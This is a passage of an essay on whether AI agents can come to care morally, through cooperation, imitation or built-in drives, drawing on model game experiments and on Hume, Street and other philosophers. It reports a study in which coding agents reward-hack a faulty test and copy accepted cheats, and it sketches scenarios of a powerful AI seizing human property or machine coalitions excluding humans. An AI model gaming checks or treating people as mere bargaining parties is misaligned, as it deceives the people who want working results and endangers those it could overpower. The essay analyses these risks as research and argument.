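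Reasoning may help models identify what a game rewards. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that three recent reasoning models cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperation is also best for the player. Models without reasoning did not show the same understanding of the incentives, and they responded less to the partner's strategy in the main experiment. On this evidence, reasoning ties a model's behaviour more closely to its goals and incentives, so it reduces giving when the goal is to earn points and giving loses them.

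The last round of a game is a good test of whether a model is cooperating for gain, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Affonso told models they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, which is what Byrnes's planner would do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

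The figures for single models are rough, because frontier models played each version of a game against each opponent only once. Claude's behaviour could reflect something like an intrinsic motive to cooperate, or a failure to work out that cooperating in the last round brings no later benefit. If Claude does have such a motive, it more likely comes from training than from the ten rounds it had just played. Instructions may also override the motive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as cooperative as Opus in these games, but it almost always exploited its partners in the one-off games of Tewolde and colleagues, where it was told to maximise its own points.

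### When cheating spreads

Groups of agents can also develop shared habits that nobody wants. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests was faulty, and no correct solution could pass it. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to fool the test.

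In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

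Disapproval had a limited effect. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In teams with one planted cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

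This partly resembles the norm-learning mechanism that Sripada and Stich propose. The agents seem to have inferred what was permitted from what the group accepted, and some gave this as their reason. But every honest solution had failed, and the record they saw also contained code that worked, so they may just have copied a useful method. The group also did not punish agents for being honest, which it would have done if cheating had become a norm.

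The habit of cheating sometimes carried over to new problems, but not always. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

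An agent that shares a trick for getting past a test cooperates with its teammates, but the person who wanted working code loses out. Agents that learn their standards from one another can therefore work well together and still treat outsiders badly, much as the thieves in Curry's example loyally help each other rob a bank.

### Morality by imitation

Language models suggest that copying is a third route to human morality, one that requires neither human drives nor a history of bargaining. Human writing contains people's moral judgements, whatever their origin, including some that no simple theory of cooperation predicts, such as concern for animals and future people. A model that learns to continue this writing has to learn a good deal about what people approve of and why.

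A system without the brain's machinery could learn from human writing to make moral judgments as humans do, whether or not brain-based views are right about how humans came to care. But human writing also contains cruelty, fraud and effective advice on how to cheat, and Vaid's agents readily copied bad examples. Developers therefore train models further to bring out the parts of human morality they want.

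In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how well such training carries over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents explaining the values Anthropic wants Claude to have also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits.

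A model that learns reasons may learn more than one that learns only correct responses. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Imitation can evidently transmit a lot of moral knowledge, but it is much less reliable at producing motives that hold in unfamiliar situations. People with psychopathy also show a gap between moral knowledge and motive, though in a different form.

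### Growing cooperation instead of copying it

Softmax, a small San Francisco company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, hopes to produce cooperation through interaction. According to its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, most AI companies try to make a system obey a person or a set of rules, which works badly if the person or the rules are wrong. The statement's alternative is "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing, as the cells of a body do.

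Softmax plans to train learning agents together in simple game-like worlds until small groups learn to align with each other. Each successful group would then act as a single larger agent and learn to align with other groups, until the agents could do the same with humans. The mission statement reports no experiments that achieve these aims. In 2026 the company also offered multiplayer games in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate, as described in *Train, eval, test, repeat*. Such games could help researchers study social behaviour, but coding agents built on language models start with morality already learned from humans.

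The comparison with cells is also weaker than it looks. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so Alger and Weibull's theory would predict extreme generosity between them, but humans and AI systems are not copies of each other. Softmax would need to show that agents with different origins and goals can come to share a goal, and that they keep it even when they would benefit from leaving the group.

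### An experiment without human data

To separate the three routes, researchers would have to train agents that have never seen human text or behaviour. They have done some of this work. Tewolde and colleagues note that artificial learners tend to end up exploiting each other in one-off games, while Geng and colleagues' learners could sustain cooperation in repeated games. Cooperative behaviour can therefore arise from interaction alone, but whether norms or concern can too is still an open question.

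A fuller experiment could train four populations in the same simulated world:

- **Interaction:** agents with purely selfish rewards play repeated games, remember one another and can change partners.
- **Drive:** agents play the same games but also get a small built-in reward when a partner does well.
- **Imitation:** agents learn from records of human behaviour and never play with each other during training.
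- **Control:** agents with selfish rewards play only one-off games with strangers.

The world should also meet as many of Millidge's conditions as possible, such as roughly equal power, so that a failure would count against the theory.

After training, the researchers would put the agents in situations where kindness no longer benefits them. Three kinds of agent could look identical until then:

| Test | A selfish planner | An agent with a habit of giving | An agent that cares |
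|---|---|---|---|
| **An announced final round** | Refuses | Gives, then learns to stop | Gives |
| **A harmless agent that can't repay** | Ignores it | Helps, then learns to stop | Helps |
| **A world where giving no longer pays** | Stops once it notices | Drops giving as fast as other useless habits | Keeps giving for longer |

The last test needs a comparison, because any trained behaviour takes time to disappear. Agents could also learn an equally useful habit that affects nobody else, such as always taking the left-hand path to food. If giving and taking the left-hand path fade at the same rate once they stop being useful, Byrnes is right that interaction produced only a habit. If giving lasts much longer, interaction has produced something more like an intrinsic motive. To test for norms, the researchers could let agents give up some of their own reward to punish a cheat who had harmed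 somebody else, and see whether they still did so when nobody was watching.

If the interaction population passed these tests and the control population failed them, that would be strong evidence that cooperation can create moral motives without human machinery. If only the drive population passed, that would support the brain-based view, though other drives might work as well as the one the researchers chose. If only the imitation population passed, that would suggest that artificial agents get human morality mainly from humans.

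A negative result would be harder to interpret. An agent that is too simple to represent another agent's welfare can't care about it, so the failure of small agents in a simple world would prove little. More capable agents are difficult to train without human text, because language models get most of their general knowledge from it. Researchers could try to remove everything about people from the training text and leave the mathematics and engineering, but even an engineering manual contains judgments about whose safety matters.

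## Whether morality binds agents outside the bargain

Experiments could show which agents come to care about others, but not whether those that don't would have any reason to behave well. If morality is a bargain among agents that can help and harm one another, it is unclear why it should protect anyone too weak to take part, or bind anyone who can safely break it.

### Creatures too weak to resist

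In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist people or make them regret mistreating it. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would have no duties of justice toward them. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to give up whatever people wanted, and human kindness would be their only protection.

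This follows from Hume's view that justice exists because it is useful. In the repeated donation game, giving is worthwhile because the partner would otherwise stop giving. A partner that can never give has nothing to withhold, so each gift to it is a loss of 1 unit, however often the two meet.

Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans' much greater power "tempted" them to imagine that Native Americans were in it too, and to abandon justice and even humanity toward them. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, points out that Hume does not explain what made this treatment unjust as well as inhumane. One possible answer is that the Europeans were wrong about the facts, because Native Americans could trade and fight back. But if justice depends on strength, the stronger party has a motive to underestimate the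 weaker one. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* describes a seemingly inexhaustible human ability to invent justifications for cruelty to animals and to other people.

Much therefore depends on natural sympathy. Sugden argues that the duties it creates are no weaker than duties of justice, though different feelings produce the two kinds of duty. For Hume, a father's duty to care for his children is as strict as a debtor's duty to repay a loan, and the rich have a moral obligation to share with people in need.

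Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, doubts that sympathy protects the vulnerable well enough. On Hume's account, people can feel for anyone, however distant, but they act mainly for family and friends, and nobody counts as vicious for doing no more. They can also tell themselves that a distant sufferer has someone closer to help. Even people who have someone close are not always safe, because the greatest threats often come from those nearest to them. Zagorac's criticism seems right. When sympathy fails between equals, the victim can still retaliate or find another partner, options the weak lack.

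### Attempts to include the weak

Gauthier bases morality on agreements that rational agents would choose to keep, and he accepts that such a morality excludes some beings. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he writes that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Gauthier forbids bargainers to improve their own position by making others worse off, but this rule applies only between people who stand to gain from cooperating, so it does not protect anyone who has nothing to offer.

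The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to show that a system of mutual advantage can protect people who contribute nothing. Sugden explains the idea with a game based on the collections that British workers once took for sick colleagues. In each round one member of the group falls sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. A worker who refuses to help somebody in good standing loses his own good standing, and gets no help until he has contributed again. Vanderschraaf's version adds members who can fall sick but can never contribute, and they always keep their good standing.

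Suppose a group of ten has two such members, and each contribution takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the sick person. A worker who refuses to help one of the two saves 1 unit. But he has a one-in-ten chance of falling sick in the next round, and would then miss seven contributions worth 21 units. Helping is therefore in his interest if the chance of another round is above about 45%.

A rule that protects the weak and a rule that leaves them out can therefore each be an equilibrium. The eight able workers do better under the second rule, averaging 1.4 units per round if they help only each other and 1.2 if they also help the other two. Sugden concludes that the relationship with the weak members is not mutually advantageous. He thinks a scheme like this would begin among people who can help one another, then extend to the others through kindness or a slight stretching of the rule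 from "everyone should contribute" to "everyone who can should contribute". Once the wider rule exists, self-interest helps maintain it.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the claim that such theories cannot protect the weak from the claim that they protect them only by luck. An example like Vanderschraaf's refutes the first claim but not the second. It also shows that the theory settles little about who is protected. Vanderschraaf himself thinks the theory may include too much, since a group could just as well protect embryos.

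Other contract theorists change the terms of the bargain. Rawls put people behind a veil of ignorance. However, he set aside disabilities so severe that a person could not cooperate in the usual sense, and said that no account of justice should be expected to cover all of right and wrong. T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. A person with no bargaining power can still reasonably object to being tortured, so Scanlon's test protects the weak much better than Gauthier's. But the test matters only to agents who want to be able to justify their conduct to others, and that wish does not come from bargaining.

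### When humans are the weaker party

The same argument would apply to humans if an AI system became too strong for people to resist. They would then be in the position of Hume's imaginary creatures, and would keep their homes and farms only with the system's permission.

Suppose the system could gain 60 units by trading with humans, or 80 by seizing everything they own. It would prefer seizure, even though humans would have plenty to sell. If resistance reduced the value of seizure by 30 units, seizure would be worth only 50 and the system would trade. Humans would not need to be its equals, but they would need to be able to make seizure worth less than trade.

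Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that artificial agents could negotiate terms with people and keep to them without human feelings such as guilt or loyalty. They would need to be able to represent what others want, predict the results of their actions and regulate their own behaviour. Railton compares them with governments, companies and universities, which make and honour agreements though they have no emotions of their own.

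This is plausible for agents that need human cooperation, as companies need workers and customers. But Hume also considered beings that could each survive and reproduce alone, and he thought they would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. A system that could run its own mines, factories and power stations would be much closer to one of those beings than to a company.

Humans also could not count on the kindness that protects Hume's weak creatures. In the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, Hume explains that the sentiment of humanity can support a shared morality because it is the same in everyone and extends to everyone. He says people will never be wholly indifferent to the public good "while the human heart is compounded of the same elements as at present", but a mind with different elements might be wholly indifferent to it. The dispute between brain-based and cooperation-based views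 matters most here, because an agent that does not need humans will treat them well only if it cares about them.

The situation changes if there are many strong agents because, as Millidge points out, an agent more powerful than any other may still be weaker than all the others combined. He expects that if one AI system cared only about making paperclips and most others did not, the others would have strong reasons to unite against it. He therefore thinks it would help to have as many systems as possible with values that people can accept, even if those values differ.

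Whether humans would benefit from such a coalition depends on whether it needs them. Suppose power adds up, and system A has 40 units, systems B and C have 19 each, and humans have 5. B and C together have 38, so they need the humans' help to restrain A and have a reason to offer them something in return. If B and C had 25 each, they could restrain A without help, and the humans' 5 units would be worth nothing to them. Even in the first case, A could break up the coalition by making B a better offer.

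Machine coalitions could therefore leave humans out, as some readers of Millidge's talk feared, even if the machines were not hostile. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could take a fuller part in a society of AI systems. Faster communication would make people easier to deal with, but it would protect them only if they could then contribute something the machines could not easily get elsewhere.

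Hume describes another way for a weaker group to gain a share of power. He thought men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women could commonly "break the confederacy" through charm and skilful persuasion. Humans might likewise find allies among AI systems. But Hume's example depends on men wanting women's affection, and AI systems might want nothing comparable from humans.

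A strong agent might also protect the weak as insurance, if it expected a stronger agent to appear later. But if nothing could threaten that later agent, it would have no selfish reason to honour the custom of protecting the weak. And a custom that strong agents adopted for their own protection might cover only outdated AI systems.

### The sensible knave

Some agents can take part in the bargain and profit from it, but break its rules whenever that is safe. Hume calls such a person a "sensible knave". The knave accepts that no society could survive without respect for property, but thinks an occasional theft or broken promise could make him much richer without noticeably damaging society. Honesty may be the best policy in general, so he usually follows it, but he takes advantage of all the exceptions.

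Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer the knave would accept. A knave who feels no reluctance to do something base has already lost a considerable motive to be good. Hume still argues that most decent people hate treachery too much to commit it for any profit, and that peace of mind and a clear conscience are important to happiness. He adds that knaves who intend to cheat only in moderation tend to give in to temptation, go too far and lose everybody's trust. In his view, even a knave who is never caught has exchanged the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

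*Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) interprets this as an argument about pleasure, in which a life of modest wealth and intellectual cultivation is more enjoyable and more secure than a life of luxury. That may be good advice for many people, but an agent with no conscience and no taste for good conversation would have to worry only about getting caught, and the better it judged risks, the less it would have to worry. Sugden notes that Hume had claimed in the *Treatise* that injustice is always against a person's long-term interest, even in a large society, and suggests that Hume may have changed his mind by the time he wrote about the knave.

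The modern theories have much the same difficulty. Binmore could tell the knave that other people are watching, but that doesn't answer him when nobody is. Gauthier could tell him that people make better offers to partners they can trust, but the knave already gets those offers because people wrongly trust him. Universal moral grammar could explain why he recognises theft as forbidden, but not why he should care. If he is an ordinary human, Byrnes could warn him that he will probably feel worse afterwards than he expects, but this is a claim about human brains that might be false of a psychopath or a machine.

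Railton observes that manipulative people can do very well by exploiting a trusting community, but that no known human community consists mainly of such people. A community of manipulators would have few trusting people to exploit, which is a good reason for everyone else to discourage manipulation. But this doesn't give an individual manipulator a reason to stop, unless he already cares what would happen if everyone did the same.

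None of these replies shows that a knave has made a mistake if he has judged the risks correctly and feels no remorse. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, can reply that cheating is wrong and that the knave has a reason not to cheat, whatever he wants. If they are right, the same would be true of an AI system with nothing to fear from humans.

### Darwin's bees

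Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, explained conscience without assuming any such facts. In his view, a social animal's attachment to its companions is always present, while desires such as hunger are strong but brief. Once the animal became intelligent enough to remember and compare its actions, it would feel dissatisfied whenever it had let such a desire override that attachment. Language would then let the group express its wishes, and habit would strengthen the tendency to obey them.

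This process would give any intelligent social animal some sense of right and wrong, but not necessarily ours. In Darwin's imagined society of people raised like hive bees, sisters would feel a duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had killed infant girls for that purpose. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, feared that general acceptance of his theory would end human virtue. Darwin answered that he hoped few people's belief in the permanence of virtue was so weak.

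Few animals cooperate more closely than bees, so bees are a problem for anyone who expects cooperation by itself to lead to human morality. Male bees have no sting, and after the mating season they eat food that the hive needs. Their position is close to that of Hume's weak creatures, except that no sentiment of humanity stops their sisters from killing them. The killing benefits the hive, so a conscience built on loyalty to the hive would approve of it.

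Sidgwick's reply still has some force, because intelligent bees could question their instincts, as people do. But they would have to judge those instincts by other values. Reflection might lead them to spare their brothers if some of the bees pitied them, but otherwise it might only make the killing more efficient.

### Two evolutionary arguments

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street uses evolution to argue against moral realism. She defines realism about value as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Her first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced our evaluative attitudes. People nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay good treatment. Almost nobody thinks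 altruism deserves punishment. The judgments people widely share are the ones that would have helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, rather than complete moral judgments. She thinks language, culture and reflection build on these tendencies. She presents her evolutionary premise as well-founded speculation.

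Realists then face a dilemma. If they say that natural selection had nothing to do with the moral truth, Street argues, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. We might arrive, but only by a remarkable coincidence, so most of our moral judgments are probably wrong.

Alternatively, realists can say that our ancestors did well because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation because there is a simpler one. Parents who felt they had a reason to care for their children left more descendants than those who did not. That explains why the feeling is common, whether or not any independent moral truth supports it.

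*Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* describes a possible reply for realists. Many ordinary beliefs about the world are common because it was useful to get things right. If realists explain moral beliefs the same way, they need only one kind of explanation, while some of their opponents need two. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, also defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

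The appeal to a single explanation is not very convincing. A biologist has to mention lions to explain why people are good at noticing them, but can explain why people love their children without mentioning that loving children is good.

Richard Joyce uses the same contrast in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He asks readers to imagine believing that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovering that someone once gave them a pill that produces this belief. They should stop relying on the belief until they find independent evidence for it. Joyce thinks evolution gave people moral beliefs in a similar way, because such beliefs helped them cooperate whether or not they were true. Arithmetic passes this test because we can explain its usefulness only by assuming that it is correct. For example, someone who knows that two of three pursuing lions have given up is safer for knowing that one is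 left.

Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified unless someone finds other support for them. Street instead rejects realism, and thinks moral judgments can be true, but that their truth depends on our attitudes. On one version of such a view, a person's reasons depend on which of their values would survive careful reflection. A bee that still valued the hive above her brothers after reflecting would then have a reason to kill them, and a perfectly consistent knave would have no reason to reform.

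Both arguments weaken the case for believing in independent moral facts, because they explain why people would have moral convictions even if there were no such facts, though neither proves that there are none. A language model's agreement with us would not be independent evidence for such facts, since the model learned its moral views from human writing.

### Morality as knowledge and as technology

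Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argue in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017) that these arguments go too far, because one strand of moral thinking does track facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. True beliefs about these facts helped people choose partners and manage shared projects. On this account, at least part of morality is more like noticing lions than like taking Joyce's pill, because a full explanation of why people think cheating is wrong has to mention that cheating destroys cooperation.

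Their defence of morality is only partial, because they think moral thinking has several sources and that evolution selected for accuracy in only one. It also does not answer the knave, who understands these facts well and uses them to choose whom to cheat. It does not rule out oppression either, since slaveholders can cooperate effectively with one another. To condemn them, the theory would have to count the effects on the people they enslave, and nothing about how slaveholders cooperate requires it to.

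In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that people invented morality rather than discovered it. In his account, early humans lived in small groups and cared about one another only to a limited extent, and the failures of their altruism caused constant conflict. They developed rules to make up for those failures. On this view, ethics is a social technology, and people make progress when they improve how well it serves this function. A moral claim counts as true if it would remain part of the system through further progress.

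Kitcher's theory does not depend on moral facts that existed before people, so Street's dilemma does not arise for it in the same form. The theory still requires some way to decide what morality, as a technology, is for. If its purpose is only to keep peace among those who could otherwise disrupt the group, a cruel but stable system might do well. If its purpose is to make people respond to one another's needs, cruelty counts as a failure. But an agent that does not share that purpose has no obvious reason to adopt it.

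Any cooperating agents would need to know the kinds of facts that Sterelny and Fraser describe. Repeated exchange breaks down when cheating is too common, among machines as well as humans. Such agents would also need some technology for settling conflicts. But the rules that work for a hive differ from those that work for a village. Kitcher's history also begins with creatures that already care about one another a little. Agents that cared about nobody could settle their conflicts with contracts and enforcement, and exclude those who had nothing to offer.

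The doubts that Joyce and Street raise would also apply to any agent whose values came from a process that rewarded something other than moral truth. Training that rewards an AI system for answers people like is one such process. Only the kind of realism that Street rejects would give bees, knaves and machines the same moral reasons as everyone else. Even then, an agent might recognise those reasons and not be motivated by them, so people could have a justified complaint against it and still be unprotected.
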